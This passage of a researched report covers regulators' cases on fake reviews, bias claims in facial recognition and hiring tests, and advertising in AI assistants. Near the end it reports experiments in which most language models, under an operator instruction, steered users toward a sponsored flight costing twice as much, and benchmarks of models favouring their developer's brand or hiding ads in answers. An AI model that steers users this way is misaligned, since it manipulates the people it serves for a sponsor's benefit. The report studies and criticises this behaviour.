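TripAdvisor's automated filters examined each review before publication, and staff looked at those the filters flagged. The company said it had blocked 2.6% of submitted reviews and that fakes made up less than 1% of those on the site, though it gave AGCM no evidence for the second figure. But the filters and staff could not establish whether a reviewer had visited the hotel. TripAdvisor stated that it did not verify the facts in reviews, because it received too many, but readers reached the page that said so only after several screens. TripAdvisor's investigation team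 for Europe had five members, only one of whom knew Italian.

Posting a fake review on TripAdvisor was easy. The site did not email new users to confirm their addresses. The Italian hotel federation, Federalberghi, used an invented identity to publish a review of a hotel that had closed the year before. A journalist created a profile for a restaurant that did not exist and then reviewed it. In a review of Osteria Francescana, a restaurant in Modena, one user admitted never having been there and added that the site would publish anything.

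TripAdvisor argued that its slogans only distinguished it from other services, and that consumers did not take them as a guarantee. AGCM disagreed, because the statements were so assertive and because many of the site's visitors might not know about fake reviews. As proof of quality, TripAdvisor cited a survey in which 91% of respondents thought its reviews were accurate and matched real experiences. This weakened its argument, because the result also suggests that people believed the slogans.

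In 2015 a regional administrative court in Rome annulled the decision, reasoning that TripAdvisor had never claimed that all its reviews were true and had warned readers that it could not check them all. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, largely restored AGCM's finding but cut the fine to €100,000. The regional court was right about the literal wording, since a site with millions of reviews surely has many true ones. But a traveller reading about a particular hotel needs to know whether that hotel's reviews are true, and the slogan encouraged people to assume they were.

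When AGCM opened the case, it also suspected that hotels' paid business profiles affected their rankings. TripAdvisor denied this, and the final decision made no finding against the company on that point. Payment was central to the second case.

### Trustpilot's neutrality and the sale of invitations

Trustpilot, where LendEDU's staff and friends posted fake positive reviews, lets anyone rate a company from one to five stars. Trustpilot told Italian consumers that it was committed to neutrality and fairness in everything it did, and that it applied the same rules to companies whether or not they paid. It also said that readers could be sure a review was authentic and came from a real customer.

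On 17 March 2026 AGCM (2026) fined three Trustpilot companies €4 million in total. It objected that Trustpilot sold a tool that could raise a company's score and did not make this clear to consumers. It did not accuse the companies of selling star ratings directly.

Companies could ask Trustpilot to email their customers an invitation to write a review. The free plan allowed 50 invitations a month. Paid plans allowed 200, 500 or 5,000, and the most expensive had no limit.

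Trustpilot prohibited companies from inviting only satisfied customers, but its systems let them do so. For manual invitations, a company supplied a list of email addresses, without proof that the people on it had bought anything. Automatic invitations could be selective too, because a company could trigger one by copying Trustpilot into an email to a customer of its choice.

Trustpilot summarises a company's ratings in a TrustScore, an average that gives more weight to recent reviews and includes seven imaginary reviews of 3.5 stars to steady a new company's score. Selective invitations can raise this score even when the company's service has not changed. Suppose all reviews have equal weight and a shop has 40 spontaneous reviews averaging 2.5 stars, which gives it a score of about 2.6. If it then invites its happiest customers and gains 200 reviews averaging 4.7, its score rises to about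 4.3. If one invitation in five produces a review, gaining those 200 reviews would take 20 months on the free plan but only about a week on the 5,000-invitation plan.

The emails AGCM seized suggest that Trustpilot's Italian sales staff understood this well. One employee warned a customer who wanted to cancel a paid plan to expect a "fall" in its TrustScore because of "organic" reviews (those people write without an invitation). Staff also offered paying companies more time to use manual invitations, although the site's published rules limited these to 90 days.

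A worse exchange came after Trustpilot's integrity team removed a group of reviews that apparently came from a single internet address and refused to restore them. An employee advised the company concerned, a paying customer, to invite the same people again manually. The form required a reference number for each person, and the employee said "1,2,3,4" would do. Trustpilot told AGCM that this was a mistake by commercial staff who did not know the rules well.

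AGCM compared organic and invited reviews of one company over a year. The monthly average ranged from 1.4 to about 3.7 stars for organic reviews and from 4 to 4.9 for invited ones. The averages were only weakly correlated (0.36), so AGCM inferred that changes in the quality of the service could not explain both. That is plausible, but it does not show which kind of review was more accurate. Angry customers are more likely to write without being asked, and Trustpilot argues that inviting everyone corrects for this, but the argument works only if companies do invite everyone.

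Invitations also affected the "Verified" label and the order of search results, both of which readers rely on. Trustpilot said the label meant it had confirmed that the reviewer had a genuine experience with the company. Its staff had sometimes checked a receipt or an order, but every review that followed an automatic invitation received the same label, and a welcome email from the company was enough to trigger an invitation. Searches by category were sorted by "Most relevant" by default, which placed companies that actively invited reviews and had at least 25 in the past year above other companies, even ones with better scores.

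Trustpilot disclosed some of this in pop-ups and on separate pages. Until January 2026, a company's profile showed the words "active subscription" in pale type, visible only after scrolling down. Trustpilot then put a clearer label, "paid Trustpilot subscription", at the top. AGCM considered this an improvement but still inadequate, because the label did not indicate that a paid plan could affect the score, the number of reviews or the ranking. AGCM's English summary, *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026), describes the site's design as typical of "dark patterns", which are interfaces that steer users away from information or choices that matter to them.

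Trustpilot (2026) announced that it would appeal. It said that in Italy the average TrustScore was 4.39 for paying companies and 4.40 for companies that actively used its free service. It also said that it had taken action against 454 paying companies worldwide in 2025, and ended the subscriptions of 121 of them for selective invitations or fake reviews.

The two averages are good evidence that paying companies do not have better scores as a group, but weaker evidence about how a plan affects the score of a company that buys it. Companies with poor organic reviews have the most reason to pay for invitations, so the paying group might have scored lower without them. A before-and-after comparison would be more informative, and Trustpilot gave one in its marketing, where it told companies that 94% of new users who automated their invitations had seen their TrustScore rise. AGCM objected that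 Trustpilot did not clearly tell consumers that payment might affect a company's score. It did not claim that payment guaranteed a better one.

### The FTC's rule on sites that pose as independent

In August 2024 the FTC adopted a rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. It bans most of what LendEDU did to promote itself, including reviews from invented customers and from insiders who didn't disclose their connection to the company. It also lets the FTC seek a penalty for a company's first offence if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation.

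One provision prohibits a business from misrepresenting that a website or organisation it controls provides independent reviews of a category of products that includes its own. The FTC had already brought such a case under Section 5 in 2017, against two brothers who ran supposedly independent sites that recommended the trampolines they sold.

The provision applies only to businesses that review their own products. Spinwise's claim to be unbiased would break the rule if a washing machine manufacturer secretly owned the app, but not if the app merely took commissions from manufacturers. LendEDU's paid rankings would also fall outside the provision. The provision excludes consumer reviews, so it does not cover Yelp or Trustpilot. Another part of the rule forbids sellers to present the reviews on their sites as complete when they have hidden negative ones, but it too covers only reviews of what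 the business itself sells. The FTC would still have to use Section 5 against a platform that exaggerated its neutrality.

In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule. Such letters ask companies to correct their conduct but do not establish that the companies broke the law.

### European duties to check reviews

European Union law places more responsibility on the sites that publish reviews. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required traders that give access to consumer reviews to explain whether and how they ensure that reviewers bought or used the product. A site may say that it makes no checks, but the directive's blacklist bans it from stating that its reviews come from real customers unless it takes reasonable and proportionate steps to verify this. AGCM applied the Italian version of this ban to Trustpilot.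 The ban had not been available to it against TripAdvisor in 2014.

The United Kingdom goes further by requiring businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, even if they have never claimed that the reviews are genuine. This duty, in force since April 2025, also covers reviews that conceal a payment or other incentive. Under the older law, the Competition and Markets Authority obtained promises from Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025 to improve how they detect fake reviews and punish those responsible.

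Italy has since added its own stricter rules. A law that took effect in April 2026 requires reviewers to have used the service and to write within 30 days, without discounts or other rewards, according to Williams (2026) in *Online review scam, the sting is triggered*. Businesses can also contest reviews that are more than two years old and no longer reflect the service. Businessonline.it's *Le nuove regole per recensioni di prodotti, ristoranti, alberghi, servizi definite dall'Antitrust* (2026) identifies the law as Law 34/2026.

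In October, AGCM published guidelines on applying the law. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Stop alle recensioni false* (2026) reports that they target selective invitations, the practice at the centre of the Trustpilot case. A consumer association protested that the law was terrible and restricted freedom of expression. The 30-day limit does seem likely to exclude some honest reviewers, such as a hotel guest who spends two months trying to get a refund before posting a review.

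## IntelliVision and AI systems sold as free of bias

A claim that facial recognition software is unbiased is much easier to test than the same claim about a review platform, where outsiders seldom know which reviews are genuine. The tester knows whose face is in each photograph and can count the software's mistakes separately for women and men, or for people from different parts of the world. In December 2024 the FTC relied on such results in a case against IntelliVision, a Californian company that had advertised "zero gender or racial bias".

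### What IntelliVision claimed and what it had

IntelliVision sold its software to manufacturers and other large customers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart home panel that people unlock by scanning their faces. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company said on its website that its software lacked bias because of "model training with millions of faces from datasets from around the world". But IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Variants may help software recognize faces from new angles or in poor light, but they add no new people, so they don't correct the underrepresentation of a group in the original images.

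The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests facial recognition algorithms. It has found that many wrongly match the faces of West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian people significantly more often than those of Eastern Europeans, and women's faces more often than men's. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published results on its public website showing that their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth.

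NIST's test results also undercut IntelliVision's claim to trade customers that its accuracy rate was one of the highest on the market. In December 2023, its algorithms did not rank in NIST's top 100 for recognising two photographs of the same person. They did somewhat better at finding a face in a database. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that they ranked 74th and 95th on that task.

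The FTC charged IntelliVision with falsely or misleadingly claiming that its software had a certain accuracy and training data, that it was free of bias, and that no photo or video could fool it. For the last two claims, the FTC also alleged, as an alternative, that the company had no adequate support when it made them. This alternative made the bias charge safer because IntelliVision had no testing to support its claim. Proving the claim false would be harder, since the complaint does not state how large the gaps between groups were, and region of birth is only a rough substitute for race.

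### How a low error rate can hide a gap

Facial recognition makes two kinds of error. A false positive treats two people as the same person, and a false negative fails to recognise the right person. Suppose a tester tests a face-operated door lock with 10,000 attempts by strangers and 10,000 by owners. Most attempts involve people from group A, and each stranger belongs to the same group as the owner.

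| | Strangers let in (false positives) | Owners locked out (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 of 9,000 (0.1%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Group B | 11 of 1,000 (1.1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the lock keeps out 99.8% of strangers, even though a stranger is 11 times as likely to get past it if the owner belongs to group B. The claim that the lock is "unbiased" is false if it means that the lock protects both groups equally well, but true if it means that the lock is equally convenient for both.

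The manufacturer could set the lock to require a closer match before it opens for anyone in group B. Fewer strangers would get in, but the lock would also shut out more owners from that group, so the second column would become unequal. Better training data might narrow both gaps at once.

A small test can also miss bias. With only 100 attempts by strangers from each group, there is about a 30% chance that the lock would let nobody in, and the manufacturer might wrongly conclude that it had no bias to report.

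### The meaning of "bias" that the FTC left open

The complaint treats differences in error rates between groups as evidence of bias, but it does not define bias or specify how big a difference would be acceptable. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the agency's chair, wanted both left open. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he supported the other charges "without reservation" but worried that people would read the bias charge as a ruling that unbiased software must have equal false-positive and false-negative rates across race and sex.

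He considered the definition of bias "open to philosophical and political dispute". Someone might instead ask whether the developers meant to discriminate, or how carefully they tried to avoid artificial disparities in training. They might also ask whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world, or a limit on what anyone can know that would be impossible or too expensive to overcome.

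Ferguson voted for the charge because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without explaining it. In his view, the company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. This reasoning follows from the FTC's older rule on claims with more than one reasonable meaning, and it means the agency does not have to choose a theory of fairness.

The reasoning is convincing for an absolute claim like "zero", which rules out even a small gap. It is harder to apply to a company that only calls its software "fair", because the company cannot easily predict every reading an agency will consider reasonable. The safest course is to state what was measured, for instance that false-positive rates for men and women differed by less than a given amount in a named test. Ferguson's approach could also extend to political bias. The FTC concedes in a footnote to its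 2026 proposal, which Sayyed quotes, that the exact line there "may be difficult to draw".

### The testing that the order requires

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The FTC received no public comments and approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. The order requires no payment but bars the company for 20 years from misrepresenting how its facial recognition performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

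Before IntelliVision claims accuracy or a lack of bias again, it must have "competent and reliable testing" that supports the claim. Under the FTC's definition, qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. The company must record the results and methods, the number of images, the number of different people in them, and any technique it used to alter the images. Those last two details would show whether it had again counted 100,000 people as millions. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results.

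The order does not require IntelliVision's software to be equally accurate for all demographic groups, and it sets no limit on the difference in accuracy between them. It requires demographic records only "if applicable", although the company could hardly support a claim of no racial bias without separate results for each group. Under the order, IntelliVision can keep selling the same software if it makes no claims about bias.

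### The 2021 warning about "100% unbiased" decisions

The FTC had warned companies about such promises in an April 2021 post on its business blog. It gave the example of a developer who promises clients "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from an algorithm built with data that lacks racial or gender diversity. The FTC wrote that the result could be deception, discrimination and an enforcement action. It advised companies to test their algorithms before using them and periodically afterwards, and stressed that claims made to business customers also need evidence.

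It is unclear whether the 2021 post still counts as FTC guidance. In March 2025 the agency deleted more than 300 posts critical of large technology and AI companies, most of them from Lina Khan's time as chair, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. It later removed more posts about AI, as Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses* reports. The 2021 post dates from shortly before Khan took office.

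The post's warning about exaggerated claims still applies because it restates Section 5, and the FTC has continued to bring cases over such claims under Ferguson. The post also suggested that selling a racially biased algorithm could be an unfair practice regardless of what the seller promised. The current FTC seems unlikely to pursue that theory, since its 2026 proposal treats some attempts to correct bias as a source of deception.

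### Aon's "bias-free" hiring tests

Aon, a consulting company that says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year, closely resembled the invented hiring developer. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, asked the FTC to investigate Aon. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) quotes Aon web pages that called its assessments "bias-free" and promised "no adverse impact". Some pages described them as "scientifically proven not to have bias for or against any groups of applicants". The last claim is an establishment claim, so Aon would need the scientific proof it mentions.

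A guide for job applicants went even further, wrongly claiming that "there is no possibility of bias" in online tests because they need no supervisors. Even without a prejudiced supervisor, a test's questions or scoring can put some people at a disadvantage.

The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) reports results from Aon's own study of gridChallenge, a cognitive test in the form of a game. In that study, every non-white group scored lower on average than white test-takers, and the gap was largest for Black test-takers.

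This is strong evidence against "bias-free" if the phrase means equal average scores. It is less direct evidence against "no adverse impact", because employment lawyers use that term for gaps in selection rates. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Suppose 95% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants pass a test with a low pass mark. The second rate is 92% of the first, so the test satisfies the rule. With a higher pass mark, the same test might pass 45% and 27%, a ratio of 60%. Aon therefore could not safely promise "no adverse impact" without knowing where each employer would set the mark. Its marketing highlighted one customer that had screened out 62% of applicants.

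The evidence on disability was more indirect. Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, repeatedly asks applicants which of two statements they agree with more. An autistic applicant, an ACLU client, remembered the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". A questionnaire clinicians use to screen for autism contains a very similar item. The ACLU also argued that traits the test measures, such as "Positivity" and "Composure", overlap with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Aon's video interview tool, vidAssess-AI, builds on the same test.

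The similarities make lower scores likely, but the ACLU had no scores broken down by disability. Aon had advertised that it designed ADEPT-15 to have minimal differences by disability status, and it cited a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. That comparison counts people who don't disclose a diagnosis as non-disabled, so it would miss a disadvantage to them. The ACLU saw no sign that Aon had taken even basic steps to check the risk for autistic people or those with mental health conditions. Under the substantiation rule, Aon would have to produce evidence for its advertised claim.

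The FTC has announced no action on the complaint. One possible reason is that Aon's customers include companies as large as Deloitte and Procter & Gamble. Atleson (2025), a former FTC attorney, writes in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* that when the FTC protects business customers, it tends to focus on small and medium-sized ones, and that big firms can presumably look after themselves. But job applicants cannot choose which test they take, and Aon had told them directly that bias was impossible.

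The ACLU had also filed discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, against Aon and an employer. A later complaint, *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025), accuses the employer MarketStar of using Aon's tests despite clear evidence of bias. Such discrimination claims concern how the tests affect applicants, so they can succeed even if the seller never advertised the tests as fair.

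Such disputes may lead vendors to make more promises about bias. In *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, the law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to make sure AI vendors commit explicitly to being "bias-free". A vendor that agrees without testing its product makes the kind of express claim for which the FTC pursued IntelliVision.

### Workado and the 98% detector

An accuracy percentage is easier to define than "bias", but it can still mislead if it comes from the wrong test. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

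The 98.3% figure was a real result for academic writing, but Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results online. Its best overall accuracy there was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado had not tested the model itself and had used only the favourable figure.

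Atleson quotes an FTC official who said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true for AI-written text but too harsh overall. If half the non-academic texts were AI-written and the 53.2% and 74.5% accuracy figures come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human-written texts correctly, because 53.2% and 95.8% average 74.5%. A coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them. As with the door lock, the overall figure doesn't show how different the two error rates are, and a customer who wants to catch AI-written text cares mostly about the higher one.

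The FTC approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also keep records explaining why its test data suit the product's expected uses, along with any tables that count each type of error. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing in the Workado case. EPIC also asked the agency to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. The FTC declined in letters published with its final order, reasoning that a ban on unsupported claims already addressed the conduct in the complaint.

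The final order may also be weaker than the one the FTC first described. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) listed a duty to publish a description of the evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although one of its clauses still refers to it by name. Customers will have to trust that Workado has evidence for any new accuracy figure, unless the company publishes it or the FTC asks to see it.

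## Assistants that carry advertising and promise independent answers

In 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would carry advertising and promised that the ads would not affect its answers. That promise is much harder for outsiders to check than Workado's accuracy figure, which came from a test that other people could repeat. OpenAI's position resembles Standard & Poor's more than LendEDU's, since OpenAI takes the money openly and denies only that it influences the answers.

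### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), writing that users need to trust that answers are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising". When it began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, it added in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that answers would always "remain independent and unbiased". OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a list of questions and answers for users, is the most specific, stating that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses".

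These promises differ in what they cover. If ChatGPT favoured a shop because OpenAI earned a commission there, OpenAI would be breaking its promise to be unbiased, at least as most people understand the word, but not its promise about ads, because a commission is not an ad. The statement about advertisers' abilities is about as firm as the "must nots" in S&P's code. It is slightly too strong, because an advertiser can still rewrite its web pages so that ChatGPT recommends it more often. OpenAI presumably means that buying an ad does not give a company this ability, and most readers will take it that way.

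OpenAI's separate promise about product recommendations has changed more. When ChatGPT began showing products with pictures and links in spring 2025, OpenAI said it accepted no payment for placement and earned no commission, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT one-ups Google with AI-driven shopping suggestions and zero ads*. That September, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some merchants inside the chat, and charged those merchants a small fee on each purchase. It still described product results as "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user" in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025).

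The assurance on OpenAI's shopping help page seems to have narrowed since. In what appears to be the earlier version of *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI described product results as "selected independently" and not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In the version online in early December 2026, it says only that the results "are not ads" and explains how it selects them. The change may be ordinary editing, but the missing words were the ones that covered commercial partners who are not advertisers.

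### How OpenAI chooses and labels the ads

OpenAI may show ads to users of the Free and Go plans, but not to those on more expensive plans. It says that it does not show ads to accounts it believes belong to minors or in conversations about health or politics. An ad normally appears below the answer, with a label and the advertiser's name. OpenAI prohibits ads that imitate ChatGPT closely enough for users to mistake them for part of the product. ChatGPT cannot see the ad by default, although a user can share it and ask about it.

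The ad system does receive information about the conversation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, and a language model that has interpreted the chat nominates candidates. An auction then picks from these candidates. In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 for advertisers who pay by the click.

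Such an auction usually ranks ads by multiplying each bid by the ad's relevance score. In a hypothetical example, one advertiser bids $4 per click and has a relevance score of 0.5, for 2.0 points. Another bids $3 and has a score of 0.8, so it wins with 2.4 points. It pays only what it needed to match its rival, which is 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50 per click. In February OpenAI said that it would show the most relevant ad first, but it now says that bids count too.

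Trivago's composite score also combined payment with other factors. But Trivago presented the top-scoring offer as its own recommendation, while ChatGPT labels the winning ad and places it below an answer that the auction should not affect.

Outsiders have some evidence about how separate ChatGPT's ad system is from the system that writes its answers. AI Beat (2026) describes an analysis of browser traffic in which ad units arrived in the same data stream as the answer, between pieces of its text. This suggests that OpenAI can choose an ad before ChatGPT finishes writing, so the order of events alone cannot guarantee independence. It does not show that the ads changed the text, since a server can combine the output of two independent systems. EconoTimes reports that a breakdown in the ad system does not delay an answer. This is good evidence that ChatGPT can answer without the ad system,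 but weaker evidence that advertising never affects what it writes.

### What changed by December 2026

The business grew quickly. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on 31 August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By then, most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, which gives OpenAI more reason to care what users do after reading an answer. EconoTimes reports that the programme reached 89 countries by October. These include much of Europe. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) repeated the promise that advertising does not influence answers, so the promise is now subject to the EU's rules on misleading practices as well as to Section 5.

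OpenAI has also tried formats that look less like ordinary ads. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. In October it announced a visual format that can appear while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). It has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

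The sponsored agent is the harder case. Its answers are advertising, so they do not break a promise about ChatGPT's answers, as long as users remember which one they are talking to. A label at the start of the conversation may not be enough to remind them twenty messages later.

### What other companies say about paid influence

Anthropic has made the broadest promise. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the company says that users of its assistant, Claude, will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude will not include unrequested product placements. The first part is easier to check than OpenAI's promise, because a single sponsored link would disprove it. The other two are just as hard to verify from outside.

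Microsoft, like OpenAI, accepts ads but separates them from the assistant's response. Google mixes the two more. Google says that ads selected by its existing ad auctions can appear above or below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them. Labels matter more for ads within a summary, because the reader sees them in the middle of the answer rather than after it.

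Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that their ads could appear in Rufus, its shopping assistant, and that Rufus might write accompanying text to suit the conversation. This falls well short of a promise of separate systems, since the assistant helps present the ad. Amazon is also a shop, so, as with Coupang, shoppers have less reason to expect neutrality from it. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reports that Amazon's advertisers can now also buy ads in ChatGPT.

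Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, started selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 and said that its own system, not the advertiser, would write the answers. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was moving away from advertising because of the risk to users' trust. An advertiser who chooses the question has some influence over the answer even if it doesn't write it. For example, "Why is this mattress good for back pain?" is likely to get a more favourable reply than "Which mattress should I buy?"

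### How money could reach an answer

Users can see an ad below an answer, but the promise of independence concerns how the answer itself is produced, which money could influence at several points.

| Route | What would make the promise false | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of web pages and product data | The system uses a source because its owner paid | Which sources appear, and whether ordinary search engines rank them as highly |
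| Ranking of products and shops | The order would be different without a payment | Whether a shop moves up after it joins a paid programme |
| Instructions to the model | Hidden text tells the model to favour a sponsor, and it complies | Leaked instructions, or brands that appear more often than their merits explain |
| Training | Developers reward answers that earn advertising revenue | Changes between versions of a model, but not the reason for them |
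| Commission on purchases | The system prefers sellers that pay the company more | Recommendations compared with published fees |

Retrieval is the hardest route to judge, because a commercial relationship can affect it without anybody buying a position. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is drawing more of its product picks from sources that supply it with data directly. These feeds may simply have more accurate prices, but they would undermine the promise of independent answers if OpenAI charged suppliers and gave their feeds priority in return. Search Engine Land compared the products in ChatGPT's results with the top 40 unpaid shopping results on Google and Bing, counting a match when the titles were nearly identical. An outside test like this can reveal where the products probably come from, but not why ChatGPT chose one over another.

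Payments to other companies can also influence an assistant's answers. An assistant that reads a comparison site like the old LendEDU may repeat a ranking that lenders paid for, even if the assistant's developer received nothing. Some tools that AI agents consult now return advertisements, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures them. A label helps if the agent takes it into account. In simulated shopping experiments by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), AI agents tended to avoid products with a "sponsored" tag and to prefer those with an endorsement. A seller who wants to influence an agent would therefore do better to pay for promotion that does not look like an ad.

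Instant Checkout raised a ranking problem that OpenAI partly disclosed. The company said that the fee did not influence product results and that it gave no preference to products available through the service. But when several merchants sold the same product, it considered "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" in deciding their order. If two shops sold the same coffee machine at the same price, and only one paid OpenAI a fee on sales through the chat, that shop could be listed first. OpenAI said this improved the user experience, which is reasonable because buying in the chat takes fewer steps. But it also earned OpenAI money, and readers who counted the list of shops among the "product results" would have got the wrong impression from the company's statement about fees.

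The problem has since shrunk. According to TechInformed, OpenAI said in March 2026 that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked flexibility, and shifted its focus to product discovery. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported that the initiative had ended. The current help page no longer mentions checkout and lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller as ranking factors. It also warns that the first price shown may not be the lowest, which Trivago never stated as plainly.

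Commission could return through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), from 13 November, describes as a way for AI agents to complete purchases with the user's approval. Owen (2026), relying on a CNBC report, says in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases "to start". If it later charged a percentage, it would earn more whenever an agent picked the more expensive of two suitable products. Pro subscribers get the wallet first, and because they see no ads, they might reasonably think that nobody is paying to influence what they buy.

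Training would leave the least evidence of advertising's influence on answers, and no advertiser would have to take part. If OpenAI rewarded a model when people clicked on ads after reading its answers, the model might learn to give slightly incomplete answers that an ad could complete. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness and not for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders cannot directly confirm this.

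OpenAI lets people on the Free plan switch ads off in exchange for lower limits, and says that this does not change the answers. A researcher could test this by putting the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and counting how often advertisers' brands appear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the share of answers that mention those brands, the researcher would need about 6,500 answers from each group. The test would detect only an influence that operates when ads are on. If advertising had changed the model's training, both groups' answers would have the same bias, and the comparison would not detect it.

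So far, outside researchers have had more success studying the ads than the answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans, a question researchers can study by collecting the ads.

### Experiments that tell assistants to favour a sponsor

Researchers cannot see the instructions that companies give their assistants, but they can write their own and see whether models follow them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues had 23 leading models help a user who wanted a flight, under an operator instruction that only mildly favored a sponsored airline. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much, yet most of the models recommended it.

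That later paper re-examined the result and tested a defence on twelve models. A user's request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. The finding is encouraging and makes intuitive sense, since it is hard to recommend an $800 flight in a table that lists the same journey for $400. But the defence works best for people who already suspect they need it. It is also less useful where the options differ in quality, because the model still determines what goes in the columns.

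These experiments show that most models would carry out such an instruction, which gives users less reason to expect that a model trained to be helpful would refuse to act against their interests. The experiments are not evidence that OpenAI or any other company has given such an instruction.

Even without a sponsor, a company may favour its own products. The benchmark *DarkBench* (2025) uses 660 prompts to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for manipulative behaviour, and one of its six categories is bias towards the developer's own brand. *DarkBench* concludes that some models were "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The behaviour is worrying, but that conclusion goes too far, since a model might rate its maker highly because its training data contained a lot of the maker's publicity. That innocent cause would not necessarily excuse a company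 under Section 5 if it had promised unbiased answers.

Brian Jay Tang and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. The participants struggled to detect the ads and even preferred answers with hidden advertising. Some were offered a disclosure they could click on, but they tended to ask the chatbot about its advertising settings instead. This result is awkward for any company that plans to rely on a link to an explanation, as Trivago did. The sample was fairly small, though, and people who had never seen advertising in a chatbot may have been less alert to it than users are now.

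*LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a larger set of material but addresses a narrower question. For each of 258 conversations, it produced four versions of the answer with an ad in a different place, then showed people the versions in pairs, six per conversation and 1,548 in all. With and without a label on the ad, people judged which version read more smoothly, which ad was easier to notice, which answer stayed more useful and which ad they would sooner click on. The 18,576 judgments can help a company place an ad where it is visible but unobtrusive, but a regulator cannot use them to determine how many ordinary users would miss the ad, because the judges knew that they were looking at ads.

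Both studies concern ads inside an answer, a format closer to Google's than to the labelled box below a ChatGPT response. They are therefore a better guide to what would happen if "more native" advertising moved into the text than to the effects of the labelled box.

### From paid search results to paid answers

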